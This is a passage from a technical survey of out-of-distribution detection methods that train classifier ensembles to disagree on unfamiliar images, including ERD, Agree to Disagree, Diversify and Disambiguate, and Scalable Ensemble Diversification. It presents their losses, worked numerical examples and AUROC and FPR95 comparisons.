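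Blur is also a questionable stand-in for unfamiliar content because it is only a covariate shift, so this training makes the heads disagree on pictures of trained classes. The disagreement loss also did not help at every threshold. On satellite pictures whose classes overlap in meaning with EuroSAT's, the three ResNet19 backbones had a worse mutual-information FPR95 with the loss (39.5%) than without it (36.0%).

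## How can an ensemble disagree on new classes and agree on known ones?

A detector that relies on disagreement can miss a street photograph because the classifiers agree on it, or flag a familiar dish, such as a bowl of ramen, because they disagree. MCD relies on two competing losses to balance these errors, one of which pushes the heads to disagree on all the unlabelled pictures, including the familiar ones. Țifrea and colleagues designed "ensembles with regularized disagreement" (ERD) specifically around this balance. Like MCD, ERD uses a labelled ID set and an unlabelled mixture.

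### One arbitrary label for each member

ERD starts from a classifier that already works well on the ID classes and makes a copy of it for each member of the ensemble. For each copy, it picks a different arbitrary class and gives every unlabelled picture that label. The first copy's label might be ramen, whether a picture shows ramen, curry or a street, while the second copy's is pho and the third's is sushi. ERD then trains each copy on its arbitrarily labelled pictures together with the original, correctly labelled ones.

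As in MCD, training on the labelled pictures limits changes in the predictions for familiar dishes much more than for a street photograph. The first member therefore learns the label "ramen" quickly for the street and slowly for an unlabelled curry. If training stops after the members have learned their labels for the street but before they have learned them for the curry, all three still recognise the curry but give the street three different labels.

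Țifrea and colleagues find the right moment by tracking each member's accuracy on a validation set of labelled ID pictures kept out of training. Once a member starts to learn to label the unlabelled curries as ramen, it also mistakes some of the validation curries for ramen, and its validation accuracy falls. They keep the weights from when this accuracy was highest. Unlike Yu and Aizawa's tuning of MCD, this choice requires no pictures marked as OOD.

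The detector's score is the total variation distance averaged over all pairs of members. With $M$ members and outputs $f_1(x), \dots, f_M(x)$, it is

$$s(x) = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f_i(x) - f_j(x) \rVert_1 .$$

If the three members predict ramen, pho and sushi respectively, each with probability 1, every pair is at distance 1 and the score is 1. If the third member has not learned its arbitrary label and also predicts ramen, the distances are 1, 1 and 0, which still average to a score of 0.67. If all three predict curry with probability 1, the score is 0.

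This score outperforms the entropy of the average prediction only when the members really differ. Țifrea and colleagues compared the two on six pairs of ID and OOD data. For ordinary ensembles, entropy was marginally better, with an average AUROC of 87% against 86%. For five-member ERD ensembles, the distance averaged 94% and the entropy only 77%.

Entropy did worst with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, as the OOD data. Its AUROC was 36%, worse than guessing, while the distance reached 100%. A likely reason is that a familiar but ambiguous picture can easily have higher entropy than one the members disagree on. When five members are certain of five different classes, their average has an entropy of $\log 5$, or 1.61. If all five instead spread their probability evenly over the same six classes, they agree completely, but the entropy is 1.79.

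### Why the wrong labels come last

The case for early stopping comes from research on label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training data. Networks tend to learn the labels that fit a general pattern first and memorise the exceptions later. When a member's arbitrary label is ramen, every picture in the unlabelled set is labelled ramen. That label is right by luck for the pictures of ramen. For the other dishes it is wrong and contradicts the labelled pictures that look like them. For the OOD pictures it is meaningless, but nothing contradicts it.

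Țifrea and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, there is a moment in training when the network fits the labelled pictures, the lucky ones and the OOD pictures, but not the wrong labels on the other dishes. The proof applies a theorem on label noise by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak. It concerns a two-layer network with very many hidden units, in which gradient descent adjusts only the first layer. The pictures must form tight clusters of similar size, and clusters with different labels must be well separated. At that moment, the network gives every input near a cluster's centre the label that most of the cluster has, so the result also covers new pictures that resemble those in the unlabelled set.

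Two of the assumptions are demanding. The first limits the share of wrong labels in any cluster. With $K$ classes, this share can be at most

$$\rho \le \frac{1}{4(K-1)},$$

which is 6.25% for five classes and 2.8% for ten. In the experiment on five CIFAR-10 classes described below, each class had about 4,000 labelled pictures and 500 unlabelled ones. An arbitrary label from another class thus made about 11% of the labels wrong. The theorem explains why the method can work, but it doesn't cover the experiments.

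The second assumption is that OOD pictures never share a cluster with a trained class, except possibly the class that supplies the arbitrary label. Suppose an unlisted noodle soup looks almost exactly like pho. Early stopping then prevents the members whose arbitrary label is ramen or sushi from learning that label for the soup, just as it does for mislabelled pho. All the members classify the soup as pho, so the detector misses it.

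The learning curves show a milder version of this problem. When the trained classes were the SVHN digits 0 to 4 and the new classes were 5 to 9, the members learned the arbitrary label on the new digits before validation accuracy started to fall, which happened after seven epochs. With five CIFAR-10 classes as ID data and the other five as new classes, the arbitrary label took longer to learn. When validation accuracy started to fall, at about epoch 8, the members had not yet learned the label for all the new-class pictures, so they did not disagree on all of them.

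### Results on new classes from the same collection

Splitting a collection by class gives a hard test, because the familiar and new pictures have the same size, source and style. Țifrea and colleagues used half the classes of each collection as ID data and the other half as new classes. They fine-tuned three networks on the unlabelled mixture and then tested them on different pictures from the same classes. The AUROC values were:

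| Collection | Ordinary ensemble | OE | MCD | Binary classifier | ERD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (5 known, 5 new) | 92% | 85% | 91% | 81% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 (5 known, 5 new) | 80% | 82% | 69% | 85% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 (50 known, 50 new) | 78% | 74% | 70% | 66% | 81% |

The most informative comparison for ERD is with a binary classifier, which Țifrea and colleagues trained to tell the labelled set from the unlabelled one, also with early stopping. It used the same data as ERD but no arbitrary labels and no ensemble. On far-OOD data, such as CIFAR-10 against SVHN, its score was already perfect to two digits, so those tests can't show any advantage of disagreement. On the split collections, ERD beat it by 4 to 15 percentage points. Yu and Aizawa's tests of MCD did not include this kind of comparison.

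One competing method, nnPU, did slightly better on SVHN, reaching 96%. It learns from positive and unlabelled examples, but Țifrea and colleagues had to give it the true share of OOD pictures in the unlabelled set. On the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 splits, it reached only 61% and 53%.

An AUROC of 89% still means many false alarms. At a threshold that catches 95% of the new-class pictures in CIFAR-10, ERD wrongly flags 43% of the familiar ones, compared with 61% for the ordinary ensemble. On CIFAR-100, ERD wrongly flags 59% and the ordinary ensemble 65%.

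Surprisingly, MCD did worse than an ordinary ensemble that never saw the unlabelled pictures. In the same study, its AUROC on far-OOD data was 97% to 100%, so the problem is specific to new classes that resemble the known ones. Țifrea and colleagues attribute the problem to too little disagreement on the new classes, even though they used OOD data to decide when to stop MCD's training.

MCD's margin may also contribute. Țifrea and colleagues kept the default settings of the published code, and in Yu and Aizawa's description the loss stays active until the average entropy difference between the heads reaches the margin of 1.2. With five classes, the difference on one picture can't exceed $\log 5$, or 1.61. If half of the unlabelled pictures are familiar and the heads agree on those, the average can't exceed 0.80. The loss then keeps pushing the heads apart throughout training, on familiar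 pictures as well. The margin can't be the whole explanation, because with 50 classes the limit is 3.91, half of which is well above 1.2, and MCD's AUROC on the CIFAR-100 split was still only 70%.

More training improves ERD. Its AUROC on the CIFAR-10 split was 93% with five members instead of three, and 96% when Țifrea and colleagues trained the five members from scratch rather than from the existing classifier. A large network trained on ImageNet-21k, a huge collection of general photographs, reached 97% on the same split. But ImageNet-21k includes the CIFAR classes, and on the SVHN split the large network reached 89%, compared with 95% for five-member ERD.

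A later test by another group was less favourable. Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, ran ERD with a different network, ResNet-18, on the same two CIFAR splits:

| Collection | Highest softmax probability | Binary classifier | ERD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (5 known, 5 new) | 75.7% | 71.8% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (50 known, 50 new) | 75.4% | 61.0% | 71.3% |

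ERD again beat the binary classifier, but both of its AUROC values were about 10 points lower than in the original study. On CIFAR-100, it did worse than the simplest baseline, which uses one ordinary classifier and no unlabelled data. Choi and colleagues trained a single network to have low confidence on the unlabelled pictures, and it did slightly better than ERD on both splits. ERD's near-OOD advantage is therefore less certain than it appeared in the original study. On far-OOD data, Choi and colleagues found an average AUROC of over 99% for ERD, much as Țifrea and colleagues had.

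Neither study gives a figure for ERD's ID accuracy. Țifrea and colleagues plot validation accuracy during fine-tuning and stop fine-tuning each member when it peaks, so the members should remain good classifiers. In their hospital example, a separate program makes the diagnoses, so the ensemble could lose some accuracy without affecting the diagnoses.

### New diseases and other limits

Țifrea and colleagues also tested ERD on a benchmark of medical pictures, including chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. Its average AUROC was 91%, compared with 85% for the best earlier method. They tested ERD on the same pictures they had used to fine-tune it, so the result measures how well it sorts a batch already collected, not how well it would do on pictures from later patients.

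The average also mixes three tasks: recognising pictures of something else entirely, corrupted pictures, and diseases absent from training. Only the last matches the hospital's problem, and all the methods did much worse on it. For new diseases in one collection of chest X-rays, a five-member ERD ensemble had an AUROC of 77%. In another collection, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), it had 46%, no better than guessing. The large pretrained network had 54% on both collections.

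ERD has to collect a batch and fine-tune on it before it can detect anything, so it can't be used in real time. Fine-tuning is fairly quick, taking about five minutes on two graphics processors in the experiments on the split collections. The batch must also contain at least a few examples of the new class, which an outbreak of an unknown disease would provide but a single patient would not.

The batch can be fairly small. With 500 familiar and 500 new pictures, a five-member ensemble had an AUROC of 87% on the CIFAR-10 split, compared with 93% for a batch of 5,000. The new pictures can also change somewhat between fine-tuning and testing. When Țifrea and colleagues fine-tuned on clean pictures of the new CIFAR-10 classes and tested on heavily corrupted pictures of the same classes, the average AUROC was 91%, compared with 85% for an ordinary ensemble. This test didn't cover new classes that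 were missing from the batch.

ERD also learns to flag familiar classes whose appearance has changed. When the unlabelled batch mixed CIFAR-10 pictures with mildly corrupted ones, ERD distinguished them with an average AUROC of 96%. On CIFAR-10v2, a set of new photographs that other researchers collected to match CIFAR-10 as closely as possible, the AUROC was 76%, or 91% when the members trained from scratch. Țifrea and colleagues treat these results as evidence of sensitivity, but they point out that a user may not want to flag such pictures. If a food app should recognise a blurred curry, flagging it is the second kind of failure, disagreement on a known class.

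### Agree to Disagree

Disagreement on known classes can also be the goal. If all cows in the training pictures stand on grass and all camels stand on sand, a classifier can label every picture correctly from the background alone. Networks tend to rely on the simplest feature that works, and the members of an ordinary ensemble tend to rely on the same one. If training forces two members to disagree on unlabelled pictures such as a cow in a desert, at least one of them has to use something other than the background. Two methods from 2022 use this idea to improve generalisation, here meaning accuracy on known classes when their surroundings or appearance change.

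Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train complete networks one after another. The first trains on the labelled pictures in the ordinary way. The second minimises the usual classification loss plus $\alpha$ times an agreement loss on the unlabelled pictures. For two classes, if $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the members give to the first class, the agreement loss is

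$$A = -\log\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\big).$$

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two members would choose different classes if each sampled a class from its own probabilities. With two classes, if both members give the same class a probability of 0.9, this is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and the loss is 1.71. If the second member gives that class only 0.1, the expression is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and the loss drops to 0.20. If the second member is undecided, at 0.5, the loss is 0.69 whatever the first member's output. In the two-class case, the loss is therefore lower for confident disagreement than for MCD's pattern of one certain head and one undecided head.

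With more than two classes, Pagliardini and colleagues take the class that one member predicts and combine all the others into a single alternative. The loss then favors confident predictions of different classes less strongly. Suppose there are ten classes and the first member gives ramen a probability of 0.9. A second member has a loss of 0.20 whether it gives pho 0.9 and ramen 0.1 or gives all ten classes equal probabilities, because ramen gets 0.1 in both cases.

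The theoretical argument bounds the first member's worst-case error on the new data. If some classifier is right on both the training data and the new data, that error can't exceed the first member's largest possible disagreement with a classifier that fits the training data. Training the second member is an attempt to find that largest disagreement, much like Step B in Saito and colleagues' domain adaptation method.

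In a small example, Pagliardini and colleagues prove that the second member then learns a different feature. Colour and shape each have two values, 0 and 1, and in the training data both always equal the label. The first member uses only colour. The unlabelled data contains the two missing combinations. When colour is 1 and shape is 0, the first member predicts 1, so the second must predict 0 to disagree. When colour is 0 and shape is 1, the second must predict 1. Its predictions therefore match the shape. The proof depends on having unlabelled data in which colour and shape differ.

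A large network may also find an easier solution. If the unlabelled pictures look different from the training pictures, the second member can learn to recognise them and give a different answer only on those, while using the same feature as the first member for everything else. Pagliardini and colleagues list this as a limitation because it doesn't help generalisation. It would be useful for OOD detection if later OOD inputs resemble the unlabelled ones.

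The right weight for the agreement loss, $\alpha$, varies greatly, and Agree to Disagree used values from 1 down to 0.000001. It favours small values when the unlabelled pictures are close to the training data, because the first member is then often right and strong pressure to disagree would push the second into mistakes. The smallest value was for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue pictures used to test whether a network can recognise tumours at a hospital absent from the training data. The better of two ordinary networks classified 80.3% of the new hospital's pictures correctly. Agree to Disagree reached 93.1% when the unlabelled pictures came from that hospital and 88.8% when they came from another.

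Pagliardini and colleagues ran two tests of uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. In the first, pairs of networks learned to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with the other eight digits as unlabelled data. The test pictures were blends of a zero and a one, including extreme blends well outside the normal range. Ordinary pairs had high entropy only near the decision boundary, while pairs trained to disagree also had high entropy far from it. The results varied considerably between runs.

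In the second test, which is closer to the ones above, ensembles of four networks learned five CIFAR-10 classes. The unlabelled data contained only pictures from the other five. On CIFAR-100 pictures, the ordinary ensembles often gave their predicted class a probability above 0.9, while the ensembles trained to disagree mostly gave theirs a probability below 0.7. ID accuracy was 91.2% for the ensembles trained to disagree and 92% for the ordinary ones. Pagliardini and colleagues give no AUROC for this test and show the probabilities only for OOD pictures, so we can't tell whether confidence stayed higher on familiar pictures, as a detector would need.

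### Diversify and Disambiguate

The second method comes from Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. It trains several heads on a shared backbone at the same time and makes their predictions statistically independent on the unlabelled pictures. The total loss is

$$\sum_i L_{\text{class}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\text{reg}}(f_i),$$

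where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual cross-entropy on labelled pictures and

$$L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i, \hat y_j) \,\|\, p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big), \qquad L_{\text{reg}}(f_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i) \,\|\, p(y)\big).$$

Here $p(\hat y_i)$ is how often head $i$ predicts each class across the unlabelled pictures, and $p(\hat y_i, \hat y_j)$ is how often heads $i$ and $j$ make each pair of predictions. $L_{\text{MI}}$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions over many inputs, and Kong and colleagues also minimise it. The regulariser $L_{\text{reg}}$ keeps each head's mix of predictions close to a chosen distribution $p(y)$, such as the mix of classes in the labelled data. Without it, a head could predict a single class for every unlabelled picture.

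The two papers disagree about what counts as diversity. Lee and colleagues argue against simply rewarding different predictions, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another may use exactly the same features. Pagliardini and colleagues object that mutual information then treats two heads that disagree on every input as if they were identical. Both points show up in an example with two classes, ramen and pho, where each head always gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9. In the first three rows, each head predicts the two classes equally often, and $p(y)$ is half and half throughout:

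| Predictions on the unlabelled pictures | Average L1 distance | Agreement loss | $L_{\text{MI}}$ | $L_{\text{reg}}$ per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same as each other | 0 | 1.71 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Always opposite to each other | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Independent of each other | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Head 1 always ramen, head 2 always pho | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.37 |

For OOD detection, the second and fourth rows are the best, since the heads disagree on every unlabelled picture and detection doesn't depend on which features they use. ERD trains its members to behave as in the fourth row on new classes. Lee and colleagues' loss penalises the second and fourth rows and favours the third, in which the two heads predict the same class for half of the pictures. This problem shrinks with more classes, because independent heads that predict each of ten classes with equal frequency agree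 on only one picture in ten.

After training, Lee and colleagues keep only one head. To choose it, they rank the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads' predictions differ, have a person label the top few, and pick the head that gets the most of these right. In one test, all the waterbirds in the training data appeared on water and all the landbirds on land. With 16 labels to choose between two heads, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble.

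The pictures at the top of such a ranking, like a waterbird on land, belong to known classes, but an OOD detector using the same score would flag them as new. Lee and colleagues don't test OOD detection, but Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues later measured it for both methods on ImageNet in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024). With pictures of plants and animals from outside the trained classes as OOD data, the best AUROC was 97.1% for Agree to Disagree, 96.9% for Diversify and Disambiguate, 96.9% for an ensemble whose members differed in their training settings, and 95.8% for an ordinary ensemble. ID accuracy was 85.2% for each of the two methods and 85.5% for each of the other ensembles.

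## Can classifiers be made to disagree without out-of-distribution data?

Most of the methods described so far train classifiers to disagree on unlabelled pictures, some of which belong to new classes. A developer who has only the labelled training set can either train several networks in the ordinary way and rely on chance to make them differ on unfamiliar inputs, or find a stand-in for OOD pictures within the training set.

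### Disagreement by chance

A deep ensemble is a set of complete networks with the same design and training data. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the training pictures in a different order. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced the method in 2017. Each network learns its own backbone, so two networks that classify the training pictures equally well may rely on different features. On an unfamiliar picture, those features may suggest different classes.

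Heads on one shared backbone lack this source of variety. Suppose a developer freezes the backbone and gives each head a single layer of weights. The cross-entropy loss is then a convex function of those weights, so it has no separate valleys in which different heads could end up. With weight decay, the loss has exactly one minimum, and every head that trains for long enough reaches it, wherever it started. In the earlier example with two features, the heads kept different values of $w_2$ only because the loss did not depend on that weight.

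A head with a hidden layer no longer has a convex loss, but it still learns from the same features and labels as the other heads. To measure how similar such classifiers can become, Rubinstein and colleagues froze all but the last two layers of a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, then trained five copies of those two layers on ImageNet from different random seeds. On OpenImages photographs that belong to none of the ImageNet classes, the five copies predicted an average of only 1.23 different classes per image, compared with 1.05 on ImageNet's validation images.

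Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much variety is lost when members share only part of their training. They trained small language models up to a certain point, then made copies and let each copy continue with the remaining text in a different order. Their measure of variety was the spread, the amount by which pooling the members' predictions lowers the average member's loss. If the members share a fraction $s$ of their training, the share of the spread that they lose, compared with fully independent models, is roughly

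$$0.857\, s^{0.445}.$$

Models that separated halfway through training lost about 63% of the spread, and those that separated 90% of the way through lost about 82%. Low-rank adapters, which add a small number of trainable weights to a fixed model, had a spread two to four times smaller than full copies made at the same late point. These results are for text prediction, not image classification. But heads on a finished, frozen backbone share even more of their training than these models did, so they probably lose at least as much of the spread.

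### Does the disagreement help, or the averaging?

Deep ensembles usually detect OOD inputs better than single networks, and a common explanation is that their members disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this explanation on larger images than the 32-by-32 ones in most earlier experiments. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and compared several scores on nine OOD datasets, which included other ImageNet classes that resemble the trained ones, plants and animals from iNaturalist, textures, medical images and random noise.

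The scores included the energy, $-\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is high when all the logits are low. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and the energy keeps it. The AUROC values were:

| Score | Average of nine collections | Similar ImageNet classes | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 85.98% | 78.18% | 89.64% |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 88.21% | 79.70% | 91.05% |
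| Average of the members' entropies | 88.07% | 79.75% | 91.67% |
| Mutual information | 83.46% | 77.94% | 81.97% |
| Energy of a single network | 88.56% | 75.96% | 90.78% |
| Average of the members' energies | 90.16% | 77.60% | 92.43% |

Mutual information, the only score here that measures disagreement alone, did worse than the entropy of a single network. The average of the members' entropies leaves out disagreement, but it did about as well as the entropy of the averaged prediction, which includes it.

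Xia and Bouganis attribute the poor result to the members' uncertainty. On most OOD pictures each member has high entropy, which limits the mutual information, because mutual information is highest when members confidently predict different classes. Consider two classes and two members. On an unfamiliar picture, the members output (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), so they are both nearly undecided and lean towards different classes. The mutual information is 0.020. On a familiar picture, they output (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), so they agree on the class and differ slightly in confidence. The mutual information is 0.036, so a detector that uses it would rank the familiar picture as more unusual.

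Mutual information did best on one collection, ImageNet-O, a set of OOD pictures that a trained ResNet had labelled with high confidence. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the ensemble members are also individually confident about these pictures, so their predictions can conflict.

They explain the success of deep ensembles much more simply. Each member is also a detector, and different members misjudge different pictures, so averaging their scores cancels some of the errors. If each score is converted into a probability that the input is OOD, the log loss of the averaged probability can't exceed the average of the members' log losses, though the ensemble may not beat its best member. If this explanation is right, averaging should also improve scores unrelated to disagreement, and the energy results are consistent with this.

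Averaging also raised ID accuracy, from a mean of 81.0% for single members to 83.7% for the ensemble. An ordinary deep ensemble therefore has no trade-off between detection and accuracy, but it takes five times as much compute to train and run.

### Larger networks tend to disagree less

Making the ensemble members larger may further reduce the disagreement that arises by chance. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Andreas Kirsch proposes that a wide network already behaves somewhat like an ensemble, because each layer averages over many units. Several wide networks would then resemble several large ensembles, whose averages are nearly the same.

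Kirsch first showed the effect with real ensembles. He divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and treated each group's average prediction as one ensemble member. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, the mutual information on pictures of house numbers shrank and the AUROC slowly fell. He then trained sets of ten simple networks of increasing width on handwritten digits. The mutual information fell on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, and accuracy hardly changed.

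In the handwriting experiment, though, the AUROC for recognising pictures of clothing as OOD rose slightly with width. AUROC depends only on how inputs rank against each other, so disagreement can shrink on all inputs without making detection worse. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath found that detection got significantly worse in a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, so the effect of width on detection seems to depend on the data.

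Some of the lost variety may still exist inside a large network. Many image classifiers average their features over all regions of a picture just before the last layer. Kirsch removed this step from several pretrained ImageNet networks, so that each region produced its own prediction, and treated these predictions as an ensemble. With up to 49 members from one ResNet, the ensemble's mutual information was often better than the original network's entropy for deciding which predictions to reject, but the results were mixed. He tested this on new photographs of the trained classes, not on OOD pictures.

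Language models show a similar decline. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared public models of different sizes and found that the spread falls as a power of the number of parameters, with exponents between 0.118 and 0.200. A model ten times as large has 24% to 37% less spread. The rest of the avoidable error fell faster, so the spread made up a larger share of the total avoidable error in larger models.

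Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried penalizing similarity between members. This increased the spread at every model size but made the individual members worse, which largely cancelled the benefit to the ensemble's predictions, so they call the penalty pointless. A detector, by contrast, needs disagreement on unfamiliar inputs and agreement on familiar ones. To get both, training has to encourage disagreement only on selected inputs, and the stand-ins for OOD data serve as those inputs.

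### Leaving out some of the classes

Vyas, Jammalamadaka and colleagues (2018), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers*, use some of the training classes as artificial outliers. For CIFAR-100, they randomly divide the 100 classes into five groups of 20 and train five networks, each of which treats a different group as OOD and learns to classify the other 80 classes.

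The loss for one network is

$$L = -\frac{1}{|X_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{x \in X_{\text{in}}} \log p(y \mid x) + \beta \max\big(m + \bar H_{\text{in}} - \bar H_{\text{out}},\; 0\big), \qquad m = 0.4,$$

where $\bar H_{\text{in}}$ is the network's average entropy on pictures of its own classes, $\bar H_{\text{out}}$ is its average entropy on the left-out classes, and $\beta$ is a weight. The second term is zero once the entropy on the left-out classes is higher by at least 0.4. MCD's loss has the same form, but it compares two heads on the same pictures, while this loss compares one network's entropy on two sets of pictures.

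The resulting ensemble should disagree more on familiar pictures than on unfamiliar ones. In the ideal case, for a picture from a trained class, four networks assign all their probability to the right class, while the fifth, which was not trained on that class, spreads its probability evenly over its own 80. For an unfamiliar picture, all five spread their probability evenly. The mutual information is then 0.50 for the familiar picture and only 0.22 for the unfamiliar one, so using it as a score would mark the familiar picture as more likely to be out-of-distribution.

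Vyas and colleagues instead average the members' confidence, which they measure as the highest probability minus the entropy. They first divide the logits by 1,000 and alter each input slightly to lower the entropy, much as ODIN does. With DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and scenes from iSUN as the OOD data, FPR95 was 23.0% with the alteration and 53.5% without it.

The ensemble beat ODIN on all the collections of real pictures. On resized LSUN scenes, for example, its FPR95 was 16.2%, against 44.0% for ODIN with the same network. It did much worse than ODIN on random noise. The DenseNet version accepted 79.7% of pictures whose pixels were drawn uniformly at random, and the Wide ResNet version accepted 99.9%, while ODIN accepted at most 0.5%. This is possibly because the artificial outliers are all natural photographs, so the training doesn't control what the networks do with noise.

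The results also depend on the choice of groups. When Vyas and colleagues repeated the DenseNet experiment with five random groupings, the average FPR95 on resized LSUN was 20.2%, somewhat worse than the 16.2% in their main comparison. For uniform noise, the average was 38.8%, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

They also compared three ways of training on the left-out classes, again with CIFAR-100 and iSUN:

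| Treatment of the left-out classes | AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An additional "unknown" label | 68.96% | 54.18% |
| Entropy difference, without a margin | 88.26% | 72.99% |
| Entropy difference, with a margin | 95.69% | 80.01% |

Adding a margin to the loss improved both detection and accuracy. Without it, the loss keeps raising the entropy on the left-out classes after they are already distinguishable, which Vyas and colleagues found leads to overfitting.

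The five networks together reached 80.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 77.7% for a single ordinary DenseNet. On CIFAR-10, they reached 95.0%, compared with 95.5% for the single network. Averaging several networks usually improves accuracy by itself, so an ordinary ensemble of five would have been a fairer comparison. Leaving classes out of each network probably lowered accuracy relative to such an ensemble. With only three groups, so that each network lacks about a third of the classes, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 76.4%. With 20 groups, it rose to 82.3%, but this required training 20 networks.

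The method isn't entirely free of OOD data either, because Vyas and colleagues used iSUN to tune their settings and to choose which version of each network to keep. They considered only versions whose accuracy was within 2 percentage points of the best so far, which limits how much accuracy they could lose by choosing a better detector.

### Disagreeing on hard training pictures

The agreement loss of Pagliardini and colleagues requires unlabelled pictures on which two ensemble members should predict different classes. It is not obvious where to get such pictures for ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied classes. Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED), a method by Rubinstein and colleagues, instead applies the loss to the labelled training pictures and gives more weight to the hard ones.

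If $\ell_n$ is the ensemble's cross-entropy on training picture $n$, and $B$ is the batch that contains the picture, its weight is

$$\alpha_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\Big(\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \ell_b\Big)^2}.$$

The numerator gives more weight to pictures that the ensemble gets wrong. The denominator keeps all the weights low early in training, when the ensemble gets almost everything wrong. For example, if the average loss in a batch is 2 early on, a picture with twice that loss has a weight of 4/4 = 1. Once the average has dropped to 0.5, a picture with twice the average loss has a weight of 1/0.25 = 4.

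The total loss for $M$ members and $N$ pictures is

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \frac{\lambda}{N M (M-1)} \sum_{n} \alpha_n \sum_{l<m} A\big(p^{(m)}(x_n),\, p^{(l)}(x_n)\big),$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the average cross-entropy of the members, $A$ is the agreement loss and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Instead of computing $A$ for all pairs, Rubinstein and colleagues choose one random pair of members for each batch. For an ensemble of five, this cut the time for one pass through the training data from 585 seconds to 53.

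In a 2025 presentation of the method, Rubinstein and colleagues give examples of pictures on which models tend to disagree. Some have several valid labels, some belong to a class that contains another class, and some are easy to confuse. SED therefore learns to disagree on ambiguous pictures of known classes, and it's an open question whether this carries over to unknown classes.

Their detection score is also new. For each class, the predictive diversity score takes the highest probability that any member gives it, then adds these values up:

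$$S(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_m\, p^{(m)}_k(x).$$

(They divide the score by $K$, which doesn't affect the ranking.) If five members are certain of five different classes, the score is 5. If all five give the same output, the score is 1, even when that output is spread evenly over all the classes. For two members, the score equals 1 plus half the L1 distance between their outputs, so it ranks inputs exactly as MCD's rule does.

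Rubinstein and colleagues trained five members with most of the pretrained transformer frozen, as in their ordinary ensembles. With ImageNet as the ID data, the results for new classes were:

| Training | Score | ID accuracy | AUROC, iNaturalist | AUROC, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | Highest probability | 85.4% | 95.8% | 90.9% |
| Ordinary ensemble | Highest average probability | 85.5% | 95.8% | 91.1% |
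| Ordinary ensemble | Diversity score | 85.5% | 59.2% | 58.9% |
| Varied training settings | Highest average probability | 85.5% | 96.9% | 92.3% |
| Agree to Disagree | Diversity score | 85.2% | 97.1% | 93.9% |
| SED | Diversity score | 82.9% | 97.7% | 94.1% |

The diversity score was almost useless for the ordinary ensemble, whose members rarely predicted different classes. Training for disagreement made it the best score in the table. SED beat Agree to Disagree by only 0.6 percentage points on iNaturalist and 0.2 on OpenImages, and its accuracy was 2.3 points lower. But SED needs no OOD pictures, whereas Agree to Disagree was trained on unlabelled pictures from ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

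A second, far more extreme version of SED was tuned to detect covariate shift. It detected mildly corrupted ImageNet pictures with an AUROC of 68.1% and severely corrupted ones with 89.4%, compared with 64.2% and 86.1% for the best ensemble without a disagreement loss. However, its ID accuracy was 1.0%, so it no longer worked as a classifier. Its five members predicted five different classes for practically every picture, familiar or not. The diversity score still separated clean from corrupted pictures to some extent. It was 3.98 on clean pictures, 4.16 on mildly corrupted ones and 4.46 on severely corrupted ones.

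Some of the paper's additional tables list an accuracy of 85.3% beside the AUROC of 97.7%, which makes it look as though detection improved without lowering accuracy. Those rows also contain the high AUROC values for corrupted pictures, so they probably combine results from ensembles tuned for different purposes. The main results, with an accuracy of 82.9%, are safer to rely on, and Rubinstein and colleagues say that the better detection lowers accuracy.

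They also tried other scores on the outputs of SED ensembles. Mutual information also measures disagreement, but its AUROC on iNaturalist was only 58.6%. This may be because it can rank inputs wrongly, as it does in the earlier two-class example. The diversity score ranks the two pictures in that example correctly, since half the L1 distance is 0.2 for the undecided members on the unfamiliar picture and 0.1 for the confident members on the familiar one. The average energy matched the diversity score on iNaturalist, at 97.7%, but was lower on OpenImages, at 90.8%. Averaging a good score that ignores disagreement is therefore still competitive, even for an ensemble trained to disagree.

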